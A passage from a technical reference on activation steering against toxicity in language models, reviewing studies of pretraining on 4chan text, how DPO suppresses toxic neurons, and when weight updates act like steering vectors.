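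Goyal and colleagues had a related problem when they replaced Gemma's 16,000-feature autoencoder with a 65,000-feature one. The larger autoencoder tended to split toxicity into narrower features, and steering with its best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller autoencoder. Adding the toxic features' directions together reduced the difference to 0.01. A tester whose single direction works only partly should therefore try both broader contrast data and several directions. Removing more dimensions also does more damage, so the tester should compare the several directions with the same number of random ones.

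An average can hide large effects that partly cancel out. If steering lowers toxicity by 0.30 on 70% of prompts and raises it by 0.40 on the other 30%, the average falls by only 0.09. The tester would probably report weak steering, even though the steering direction has a strong effect that depends on the prompt, as with some of Braun's sets of multiple-choice questions.

Looking at each prompt's change separately will expose the problem, but some prompts will get worse by chance because continuations are sampled randomly. Comparing two unsteered runs shows how many of these to expect. The tester should also set aside prompts on which the unsteered model was already harmless, since these can only stay the same or get worse. If the remaining failures cluster around one topic or group, the contrast data probably lacked examples of it.

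### A decision rule

No standard rule exists for deciding when a concept is separable, so the following one is this report's own suggestion. Its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and testers can change them, but only before the results come in.

1. Set a fixed cost budget. Perplexity on ordinary text may rise by at most 5%, and the share of coherent continuations may fall by at most 5 percentage points.
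2. Choose the layer and strength on validation prompts, then measure harm on new prompts. Repeat the measurement with 19 random directions of equal norm. The real direction must lower harm more than every random one, and its fall must exceed their average by at least a quarter of the unsteered harm score.
3. Repeat the test on a second prompt set of a different kind, such as ToxiGen after RealToxicityPrompts, without changing the direction, layer or strength. Use a second scorer whose labels come from a different source.

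The test uses 19 random directions because, if the real direction were no better than a random one, it would come first among the 20 only one time in 20. The test also requires a minimum margin, because with enough prompts even a tiny advantage over random directions would be detectable.

A concept that meets all three conditions counts as separable in that model. If it misses any, the result is undecided until the tester has searched the layers, refined the sweep, checked the direction on split data and tried several dimensions. The tester should call the concept entangled only if it still misses a condition after these checks.

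By this rule, Singh and colleagues' strongest intervention on GPT-2-large fails because it raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 139%. Their plain shift of all activations raised perplexity by 4.6%, just within the budget, and lowered toxicity from 0.39 to 0.28. That fall is large enough only if random directions lower toxicity by about 0.01 or less on average. Without results for random directions, a count of coherent continuations or a second prompt set, whether toxicity is separable in GPT-2-large remains undecided.

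## A worked case: Olmo-1B models trained with and without 4chan text

Singh and colleagues steered a finished model, so their figures can't show whether different pretraining text would have made toxicity more separable. Answering that requires several base models that differ only in their training data. Li and colleagues trained such a set for their 2025 paper, adding different amounts of 4chan text, and steered all the models the same way. They also applied SFT and DPO to the models trained on most of the mixtures, so their results show whether the models that responded best to steering also responded best to this further training.

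### Why a developer might keep toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can make a model worse at recognising toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections from two public datasets, one of which was C4, a large, cleaned collection of web pages. To test toxicity filtering, they scored the documents with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising it, even after finetuning on labelled examples.

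Heavy toxicity filtering also lowered the average score on question answering. Removing the most toxic 2% of C4 barely changed it (a gain of 0.2%), but removing 14% lowered it by 1.2% and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have done worse simply because they had less text to learn from. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average score rose by 0.7% when a filter for low-quality text removed 54% of C4. Removing the least toxic 8% improved question answering by 1.7%, and the resulting model was the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset they tried.

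They concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritise the model's ability to recognise toxicity, since later methods can curb toxic output. Li and colleagues set out to test whether those later methods work better on a model that has seen more toxic text, which would make this advice more attractive.

### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

Li and colleagues used C4 as their clean text and posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board as their toxic text. Every model got the same amount of C4, and the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. They don't recommend a share as high as 25%, and included it only to make sure they found the point where more toxic text stops helping.

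C4 is clean only by comparison with 4chan. Longpre and colleagues used a version without the usual word-list filter, and 24% of it scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Li and colleagues may have used a stricter version, but their "clean" model was probably still trained on plenty of insults.

Because the amount of C4 is constant, any damage to the models can't come from a loss of clean text, though it might have in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. But a model with more 4chan text also gets more training overall. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on C4 plus an equal amount of harmless text from another forum, which would have separated the effect of toxicity from the effect of extra, more varied text.

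These models are also small and lightly trained. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the published OLMo-1B as having 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as the clean model here was trained on. Li and colleagues use the same name but report 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. If that description is right, their models had about 350 million parameters.

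Adding 4chan text hardly changed the models' general performance. Their average score on eight standard tasks stayed at 51% or 52%. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The loss on ordinary web text was 2.60 for the clean model and 2.62 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. However, some of these tasks could hardly have revealed any damage. On ARC Challenge, for example, the models trained on all six mixtures scored 25% or 26%, about the same as guessing.

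Li and colleagues showed the models four worked examples and then asked them whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text in the training data, which agrees with what Longpre and colleagues had found.

### What the probes found

To see whether the models also represented toxicity better internally, Li and colleagues ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through the clean model and the 25% model. They recorded each attention head's activation at the last token, trained a probe for each head on four-fifths of the statements to predict people's toxicity labels, and tested it on the rest. On average, the probes were more accurate in the 25% model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval; p = 0.0002).

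A gain of about one point is small. Li and colleagues emphasize the best heads because they steer those, and the 25% model had more heads with high accuracy. But the comparison covers only two of the six mixtures, and heads within a network aren't independent. The confidence interval may therefore be a poor guide to how much the result would vary if someone retrained the models.

Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less entangled in models that have seen more of it. However, they measured overlap between directions only in their toy experiment. In the Olmo models, they measured only how accurately probes detect toxicity, which Billa and others found to be a poor predictor of how well steering works.

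The researchers also listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to the toxicity direction in each model. To find that direction, they trained probes on the residual stream with comments from a Jigsaw competition and used the layer where the probe did best. By their count, about 6 of the 50 tokens were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 25% model. The 25% model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "nearby", "prison", "Jew" and "Jews". If the steering directions resemble this one, part of any fall in the toxicity score may come from the model mentioning Jews less often.

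### Steering at equal strength

Li and colleagues steered each model using inference-time intervention on 30 attention heads. They tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, mid and strong. Each model continued 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the loss on web text.

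| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Mid | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Mid | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

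Without steering, the 10% model is more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, but with steering it is less toxic at every strength. Strong steering lowers its ToxiGen score to 2.63, compared with 19.82 for the clean model. Across all the mixtures, steered toxicity on ToxiGen falls as the share of 4chan text rises to 10%, then increases at higher shares but stays below the clean model's level.

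This turning point fits poorly with the idea that models steer better because they recognise toxicity better, since recognition kept improving beyond 10% while steering got worse. Li and colleagues did not publish probe results for the mixtures in between, which might have shown whether the internal representation also peaked at 10%.

The loss column shows that the same steering strength raised the two models' loss by different amounts. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28, a 32% rise in perplexity, and the 10% model's loss by 0.61, an 84% rise. Part of the 10% model's apparent advantage at that strength therefore comes from more damaging steering.

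### Steering at matched cost

The fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 10% model under mid steering, because their losses are similar, at 2.88 and 2.85. On ToxiGen, the 10% model is far less toxic, scoring 8.19 against the clean model's 19.82. On RealToxicityPrompts, it is slightly more toxic, scoring 14.28 against 13.33.

The next table makes the same comparison at other increases in loss, each measured from the model's own unsteered level. The table was calculated for this reference and is not a result from the paper. Figures with an asterisk are linearly interpolated between two published settings.

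| Rise in loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| 0.12 | 28.3 | 12.6* | 20.4 | 17.5* |
| 0.23 | 22.5* | 8.2 | 15.5* | 14.3 |
| 0.28 | 19.8 | 7.5* | 13.3 | 13.3* |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model leads by at least 12 points throughout. On RealToxicityPrompts, its lead shrinks from almost 5 points at the lowest cost to nothing at the highest. The smaller gaps are probably within the noise. If the scores of individual continuations have a standard deviation of about 30 points, an average over 3,000 prompts has a standard error of about half a point, before counting variation between random seeds.

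The benefit of the 4chan text therefore depends on how much capability the developer is willing to lose. Under the decision rule in the previous section, perplexity may rise by at most 5%, equivalent to a rise in loss of just under 0.05. Of the published settings, only weak steering stays within that limit. It lowered the clean model's toxicity by 12% on ToxiGen and 20% on RealToxicityPrompts, and the 10% model's by 67% and 56%. The rule also requires this reduction to exceed the one from random directions by at least a quarter of the unsteered score. The clean model would miss that margin on both datasets unless random directions made it more toxic, while the 10% model would meet it unless random directions also lowered its toxicity a lot. Li and colleagues report neither results for random directions nor a coherence check, so even the 10% model's result is undecided under the rule.

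The 10% model is also still fairly toxic at this setting. It scores 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, less than 5 points below the clean model. Its score fell more than the clean model's mostly because it started 15 points higher.

### Which set of prompts is the fairer test

The results on the two sets of prompts might differ because of how Li and colleagues found the steering directions. They don't say which text they used. ToxiGen is the most likely source, because inference-time intervention chooses attention heads by probe accuracy, and the only attention-head probes they describe use ToxiGen. The paper doesn't link to any code that could confirm this.

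If the directions did come from ToxiGen, RealToxicityPrompts is the better test of whether steering works on unfamiliar text. Using ToxiGen directions would have helped steering on ToxiGen for both models, but it could have helped more for the 10% model, since more 4chan text probably meant more heads with accurate probes on that dataset. Some of the 3,000 ToxiGen openings might even have been among the 8,960 statements used for the probes, and Li and colleagues don't mention keeping the two sets separate.

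The subject matter could also explain the difference. ToxiGen's toxic statements target 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities, which the 4chan board often attacks. The toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts is more varied. Extra 4chan text may have given the model a much better concept of attacks on minorities but only a slightly better concept of toxicity in general. To help distinguish these explanations, one could steer both models with directions from a third dataset, such as the Jigsaw comments, and score them on both sets of prompts.

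Li and colleagues also tested prompting, which doesn't depend on a steering direction. They preceded each opening with an instruction to write respectful, unbiased and non-toxic text. On ToxiGen, the clean model's toxicity score fell from 41.40 to 32.12 and the 10% model's from 49.50 to 29.07. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model's score hardly changed (31.15 to 31.00), while the 10% model's dropped from 46.08 to 24.84. With the instruction, the 10% model was less toxic than the clean model on both sets, and both models had a loss of 2.62. This is better evidence for Li and colleagues' view than the strong steering results.

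The comparison also included two methods that label toxic text during pretraining so that a prompt can later ask for harmless text. One adds a toxicity score to the text, and the other adds a sentence labeling it as toxic or non-toxic. These methods scored 22.02 and 18.99 respectively on ToxiGen, close to the weakly steered 10% model's 16.25. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, they scored 28.32 and 30.09, compared with 20.09 for the steered model, and their losses were higher (2.71 and 2.73, compared with 2.65).

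Li and colleagues write that weak steering of the 10% model detoxified better than every baseline and had the lowest loss. That is true only if the steered and prompted versions of the clean model don't count as baselines. The clean model had a lower toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts with strong steering, and a lower loss with either weak steering or prompting.

In a separate test with adversarial prompts, strong steering made both models harder to attack, and the 10% model somewhat more so.

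### Whether steering forecast the results of SFT and DPO

Li and colleagues finetuned the models on general instruction data, including datasets for web questions and code. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferred and rejected answers. They report both finetuning and DPO for five of the six mixtures.

| Share of 4chan text | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
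|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

These scores need little correction for differences in loss. After DPO, the loss was between 2.70 and 2.75 for every mixture, and after SFT it rose only from 2.68 for the clean model to 2.75 for the 20% model.

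A developer who chose the base model with the lowest unsteered toxicity would have ended up with the most toxic of the five after DPO. That model was the clean one, because unsteered toxicity rose steadily as the share of 4chan text increased from 0% to 20%. Across the five mixtures, the rank correlation between toxicity before and after DPO is −0.7 on ToxiGen and −0.6 on RealToxicityPrompts. SFT gave nearly the same order as DPO, with the clean model again the most toxic.

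Steering would have led to a better choice. The steered models were least toxic at 10%, and the DPO models were least toxic at 10% or 15%, which were less than a point apart. Steering also ranked the clean model last. However, the models were compared at equal steering strength, and Li and colleagues report the loss under steering only for the clean and 10% models. The 5%, 15% and 20% models could change places if compared at matched loss. The agreement between steering and DPO is encouraging, but with only five mixtures and two curves that both dip in the middle, it doesn't show that steering can distinguish mixtures that are close together.

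Steering was a much poorer guide to how much DPO would reduce toxicity. Strong steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 19.82, but DPO lowered it only to 38.86. Part of that gap reflects the damage strong steering does to the model, but mid steering still reached 28.31 at about the same loss as DPO.

The effect of the 4chan text was also hard to predict from steering. At a loss of about 2.72, interpolating between the steering results puts the 10% model ahead of the clean model by about 15 points on ToxiGen and 2 points on RealToxicityPrompts. After DPO, at nearly the same loss, it was ahead by 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering therefore came fairly close on ToxiGen but missed nearly all of the benefit on RealToxicityPrompts. The matched-cost comparison had also made the 4chan text look least useful on RealToxicityPrompts, so a developer relying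 on that comparison would have underestimated the text's benefit.

After SFT, the two models were almost equally toxic, with the 10% model only about 2 points better on each set. SFT had lowered the ToxiGen score much more in the 10% model (11.9 points) than in the clean model (2.1 points), most likely because it moved both towards the style of the example answers and the 10% model had further to go. DPO's result is harder to explain this way, because the 10% model started out more toxic than the clean one and ended up much less toxic.

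### Other explanations, and how far the result extends

Extra training is unlikely to account for the DPO result. The 10% model was trained on about 2 billion more tokens than the clean one, but it was no better at predicting web text. The kind of text matters more, because 4chan posts have their own slang and format, which a model can learn as a distinct style. Much of the 10% model's toxic output may belong to that style, so a push, a polite instruction or DPO can suppress most of it by moving the model away from 4chan. In the clean model, toxicity would be scattered across ordinary web writing, with no single style to avoid.

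If that is right, the experiment shows that toxicity is easier to remove when it appears in a recognisable style of text, a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. A developer could test this by training one model on C4 plus harmless 4chan posts and another on C4 plus toxic posts rewritten in the style of ordinary web pages. If toxicity is what matters, the first should steer no better than the clean model, and the second should steer about as well as the original 10% model.

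The choice of preference data limits the forecast too. UltraFeedback mostly rewards helpful answers, while a developer who cared about toxicity would add pairs in which the rejected answer is toxic. With enough of those pairs, DPO might detoxify the clean model just as well, and the choice of base model would hardly matter. Experiments with general preference data cannot test this.

A longer post-training run could also erase the differences between base models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence against this, though it studied pretraining text about AI systems rather than 4chan text. It found that the text's effects on models persisted through post-training and further finetuning on harmless tasks.

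The effect of model size is also an open question, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic text by experiment instead of copying their 10%. If the number of toxic examples matters more than their share of the data, as Merullo and colleagues found for factual relations, 10% would be far more than necessary for a large model. The 10% mixture contained about 2 billion tokens of 4chan text, which would be 0.1% of the 2 trillion tokens used to train the published OLMo-1B.

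### What later work on filtering adds

No one seems to have directly replicated the 4chan experiment. Later tests of related ideas suggest that toxicity is a special case.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing data can make a model easier to train afterwards. The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered for medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. One filter replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, and another removed whole medical documents. The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse health questions but answer general ones. The token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions nearly as often as health questions.

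According to the paper, a model can refuse health questions just by distinguishing words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic sentences mostly use words that the model also knows from harmless ones. For example, a filter would not have removed any of the words in "The family who moved in next door are animals" from the training data. Probes on the filtered models further support this explanation. They could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as before, but they had trouble telling papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease.

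*Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes a similar distinction between knowledge and behaviour. Its models trained without text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge even after attempts to train it back in. The paper also discusses why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. One suggestion, from earlier work by Maini and colleagues, is that a model sometimes needs to understand a harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model without the relevant facts can't explain how to make a pathogen, however it is prompted, but it can be rude using whatever words it knows. Li and colleagues' result is therefore no reason to add dangerous technical text to a corpus in the hope of steering against it later.

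Developers can also reduce a model's toxicity without adding toxic text to its training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to a model's toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. Toxicity was up to 10 times lower than in models trained without the method and up to 3 times lower than with alternatives such as DPO. The method works in both pretraining and finetuning. These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who compared training with and without 4chan text but didn't test limiting what the model learns from particular tokens.

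## Steering and preference training compared on the same base models

On the Olmo models, steering and DPO gave similar results for which pretraining mixture produced the least toxic model. That was one small series, so the agreement could be a coincidence. It would be more convincing if the two methods also changed a model's activations in similar ways, because a base model that responds well to one should then tend to respond well to the other. A few studies have compared them inside the same base models, and others have worked out when changing a model's weights has the same effect as adding a steering vector.

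### How DPO suppresses toxicity in GPT-2

The idea that DPO bypasses toxicity without removing it goes back to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 24 layers. They looked mainly at the feed-forward blocks, which in this model contain 4,096 small units, or neurons, per layer. Each neuron has a vector $k_i$ that determines how strongly it responds to the incoming activation $x$, and a vector $v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. Together, the neurons in a block add

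$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $m_i$ is the neuron's coefficient. If $v_i$ points towards the output vectors of slurs, a large coefficient makes slurs more likely.

Lee and colleagues found such neurons by training a toxicity probe on the last layer's activations and picking the neurons whose $v_i$ had the highest cosine similarity with the probe vector. Several of them promoted swear words or insults. To reduce the model's toxicity, the team steered it by subtracting a multiple of the probe vector from the last layer's activations, and separately trained it with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. They set the steering strength so that perplexity would be about the same as after DPO. On 1,199 openings that tend to provoke very toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity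 score from 0.453 to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.6 with steering and to 23.3 with DPO.

DPO barely changed the weights, which all kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. The toxic neurons still had the same $v_i$, but their coefficients were smaller because the activations that reached them had moved. At layer 19, the activations for different openings had shifted in roughly the same direction, out of the region where one of the most toxic neurons responds. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

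The offset builds up from tiny changes in earlier layers. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given text, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a coefficient slightly below zero. Suppose the coefficient is −0.05 and DPO adds a small vector $u$ to the neuron's $v_i$. The neuron then adds an extra $-0.05u$ to the residual stream. Thousands of these negligible contributions in the same direction can shift the activation substantially.

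To check this account, Lee and colleagues took the model after DPO and multiplied the $k_i$ of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that these neurons responded over a wider region. With the neurons active again, the toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, without an increase in perplexity. The model could therefore still produce toxic text after DPO.

A roughly constant offset that leaves the toxic neurons in place closely resembles a steering vector, but some of the resemblance may come from the training data. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations with Dathathri and colleagues' method, using their own probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity. DPO therefore trained the model to avoid text produced by pushing along the probe's direction, so it isn't surprising that steering against the same direction had a similar effect. General preference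 data, such as Li and colleagues used for the Olmo models, has no built-in connection to a probe.

### The same question in larger models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and extended it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They used activation patching to measure how much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons. They ran the base model with the coefficients of chosen neurons set to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If DPO worked by making toxic neurons less active, patching those neurons alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

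Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues had therefore found a real but small part of the effect, and that part was largest in GPT-2 Medium, the model they studied.

The rest comes from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that became less toxic into four groups, according to whether $v_i$ points towards or away from toxicity and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the coefficients of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. These four groups contain only 52% to 58% of the neurons in each model, and the others shifted the other way, cancelling part of the benefit.

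Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, 94% as much in Gemma, and 85% as much in Llama. Patching the neurons that had shifted the other way made all four models more toxic. These results support the forecast because the probe that sorts the neurons comes from the base model. A direction the base model already has seems to account for most of DPO's effect on toxicity, at least when the preference data target toxicity. The figures may be somewhat too high, since Yang and colleagues used the same 1,199 openings to sort the neurons and to test the result.

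They also designed an edit that imitates this pattern without any preference training. It changes the coefficients of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. With $w$ for the probe vector, their rules for the four groups combine into

$$m_i' = m_i - 0.01\,|m_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i \cdot w).$$

Every edited neuron then pushes the residual stream slightly further against $w$. This is a kind of steering, but it acts in every layer and the size of the push depends on the text, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time.

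| Model | Toxicity: base | Toxicity: DPO | Toxicity: edit | F1: base | F1: DPO | F1: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit reduced toxicity more than DPO did in three models and matched it in Llama. But it also made the models' writing worse, as measured by F1, the overlap between a model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real ones. F1 fell by 5% in GPT-2 Medium, 13% in Llama and 9% in the other two, while DPO never lowered it by more than 2%. The edit hardly changed loss on Wikipedia text, so a tester who relied on loss would have missed this decline.

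A stronger version, which edits 80% of the neurons, lowered toxicity to 0.045 in Llama and 0.038 in Mistral, but F1 fell by 17% and 19%, respectively. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the toxicity-test continuations were coherent, so some of those low scores may come from text that no longer makes sense. It is hard to say whether DPO or the edit is better overall without comparing them at the same F1.

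### A forecast from four models

Yang and colleagues also applied ordinary steering to each model, subtracting a multiple of the probe vector from the last layer's activations. We can therefore use their scores to check whether DPO worked best on the models that steering detoxified most, which is a simple version of the forecasting question. We calculated the percentages and rank correlations below from the published scores.

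| Model | Fall in toxicity: steering | Fall in toxicity: DPO | Rise in loss: steering | Rise in loss: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 43% | 61% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 51% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 50% | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Steering would have been a poor guide to how well DPO reduced toxicity in these models. Steering reduced toxicity most in Gemma and least in Mistral, while DPO did the reverse. The rank correlation between the two reductions is −0.8.

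The rank correlation of −0.8 is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Four of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so a result this negative would occur by chance about one time in six (a one-sided exact p of about 0.17). The correlation also depends on Mistral's toxicity score after DPO, which one of the paper's appendix tables gives as 0.221 instead of 0.191. The higher score would change the correlation to −0.4, but the lower score is probably right because it fits the paper's patching percentages for Mistral.

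The steering strengths are a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues subtracted 30 times the probe vector in GPT-2 Medium, 5 times in Mistral, 3 times in Gemma and twice in Llama. They chose these values to preserve language quality, but perplexity still rose by 12% in GPT-2 Medium, 118% in Llama and 148% in Gemma. Gemma ranked first under steering, but it also had the largest rise in perplexity of the four models. All four increases exceed the 5% limit in the decision rule suggested earlier.

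A fair comparison needs toxicity scores at weaker steering strengths, which the paper doesn't give, but we can make a rough estimate. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds which suggest that, for weak steering, the benefit grows in proportion to the strength and the loss of helpfulness grows with its square. If toxicity and loss follow the same pattern, the fall in toxicity is proportional to the square root of the rise in loss. Scaling every model to GPT-2 Medium's rise in loss of 0.11 then gives falls in toxicity of 43% for GPT-2 Medium, 16% for Gemma, 15% for Mistral and 12% for Llama. The correlation with DPO becomes zero, but it is +0.6 if we instead draw a straight line from the unsteered model to the published setting.

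The choice of steering method matters just as much. When the edit replaces probe steering, toxicity falls by 63% in GPT-2 Medium, 51% in Llama, 56% in Gemma and 75% in Mistral, and the rank correlation with DPO is +0.8. The edit raised loss by at most 0.02 in any model, so differences in added loss can't explain the correlation. Since Yang and colleagues designed the edit to imitate DPO, a positive correlation is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary steering vector. Still, the same models and DPO scores can give a correlation anywhere from −0.8 to +0.8, depending on the steering method and whether one corrects for added loss.

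Probe steering in the last layer is a poor test of separability because it may do little more than penalize certain words. Mistral may have ranked last because its toxicity depends more on context than on particular words. If so, its rank is weak evidence about how well its middle layers separate toxicity from everything else.

DPO wasn't the same in every model either. Yang and colleagues tuned the weight of a penalty for drifting from the base model, and it ranged from 0.02 to 0.1. They trained all four models on Lee and colleagues' preference pairs. GPT-2 had written those pairs, so GPT-2 Medium trained on text much like its own output, while the others trained on text from a weaker model. The four models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, any of which could affect how they respond to DPO.

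The Olmo models avoid most of these problems because they differ only in their pretraining text. Comparing them is also closer to the choice developers face, since developers usually decide what text to train on and seldom whether to start from Gemma or Mistral. The weakly positive result from the Olmo models should therefore count for more than the negative one here, even though the Olmo series has only one more data point.

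### When a weight change acts like a steering vector

With so little data comparing steering and training, it helps to know how they are related mathematically. *Why Steering Works* (2026) considers a layer that computes $Wh + b$, where $b$ is a fixed vector called the bias. Adding $\alpha v$ to the output has exactly the same effect as changing the bias to $b + \alpha v$, so every fixed steering vector is equivalent to a small weight update that training could in principle find. But not every weight update is equivalent to a fixed steering vector, because a change to $W$ adds $(\Delta W)h$ to the output, and this varies with the text.

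Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a broader but approximate equivalence. Take a feed-forward block that computes $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi$ at $W_1 h$. A small push $\Delta h$ to the block's input changes its output by about

$$W_2 D W_1\,\Delta h.$$

Small changes to the two weight matrices change the output by about

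$$W_2 D\,(\Delta W_1)\,h + (\Delta W_2)\,\phi(W_1 h).$$

Adding $\Delta h$ to the block's input has the same effect as changing $W_1$ if $W_1 \Delta h = (\Delta W_1) h$. The formula for steering the input has no equivalent of the $\Delta W_2$ term, because steering there leaves $W_2$ unchanged, but steering after the block can supply that term directly. The same argument applies to the more complicated blocks in Llama and Gemma. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend steering the residual stream after each complete layer, where steering can also substitute for changes to attention.

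The equivalence between steering and a weight update holds for one input at a time. Consider a single neuron with $W_1 = 2$, $W_2 = 3$ and a $\phi$ that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. At $h = 1$ the output is 6, and either raising $W_1$ to 2.2 or adding 0.1 to $h$ makes it 6.6. At $h = 2$, however, the same weight change raises the output by 1.2, while adding 0.1 to $h$ raises it by only 0.6. Steering can match a weight update exactly across inputs only if the steering vector changes with the input, and the vectors in a separability test are fixed.

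Fixed vectors may still come close to the accuracy of full SFT. Adila and colleagues trained steering on six reasoning and reading benchmarks, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained a small linear map in each layer, so that the steering depended on the input, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full SFT. With one fixed vector per layer, the gap grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. Because those vectors were trained on the correct answers, the experiment shows that vectors this close to SFT exist for these tasks, but not that a developer would find similar ones by estimating a direction from contrasting passages.

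The approximation also fails when changes are large, because the terms it ignores grow with the square of the change. In the one-neuron example, the output is zero at $h = -0.05$. Raising $W_1$ to 2.2 leaves it at zero, but a push of 0.1 takes $h$ above zero and switches the neuron on. DPO's changes to each weight are tiny, but steering that more than doubles perplexity, as in Llama and Gemma, probably falls well outside the range where the formulas apply.

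Steering and weight changes can't always produce the same effects, even without any approximation. A layer adds the output of its feed-forward block to the incoming activation. Suppose that activation is a single number $x$, and the block outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. An input of 2 then gives 4, and −2 gives −2. Training that rescales the block's output can turn the 4 into a 2, but it can't affect the −2, because the block contributed nothing to it. Steering that rescales the layer's whole output can halve both numbers, to 2 and −1, but it can't change only one. Adila and colleagues prove a general version for blocks whose internal features stay fixed. They found that training weights and steering together often worked better than either alone, provided that a constraint kept the two from learning the same thing.

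The most important limit on the forecast is that this mathematics doesn't determine which weight update DPO will make. Each small update corresponds to a push on the activations, but that push could point in any direction. If it is largely unrelated to the base model's toxicity direction, steering against that direction won't predict what DPO does.

### Whether DPO pushes activations in one direction

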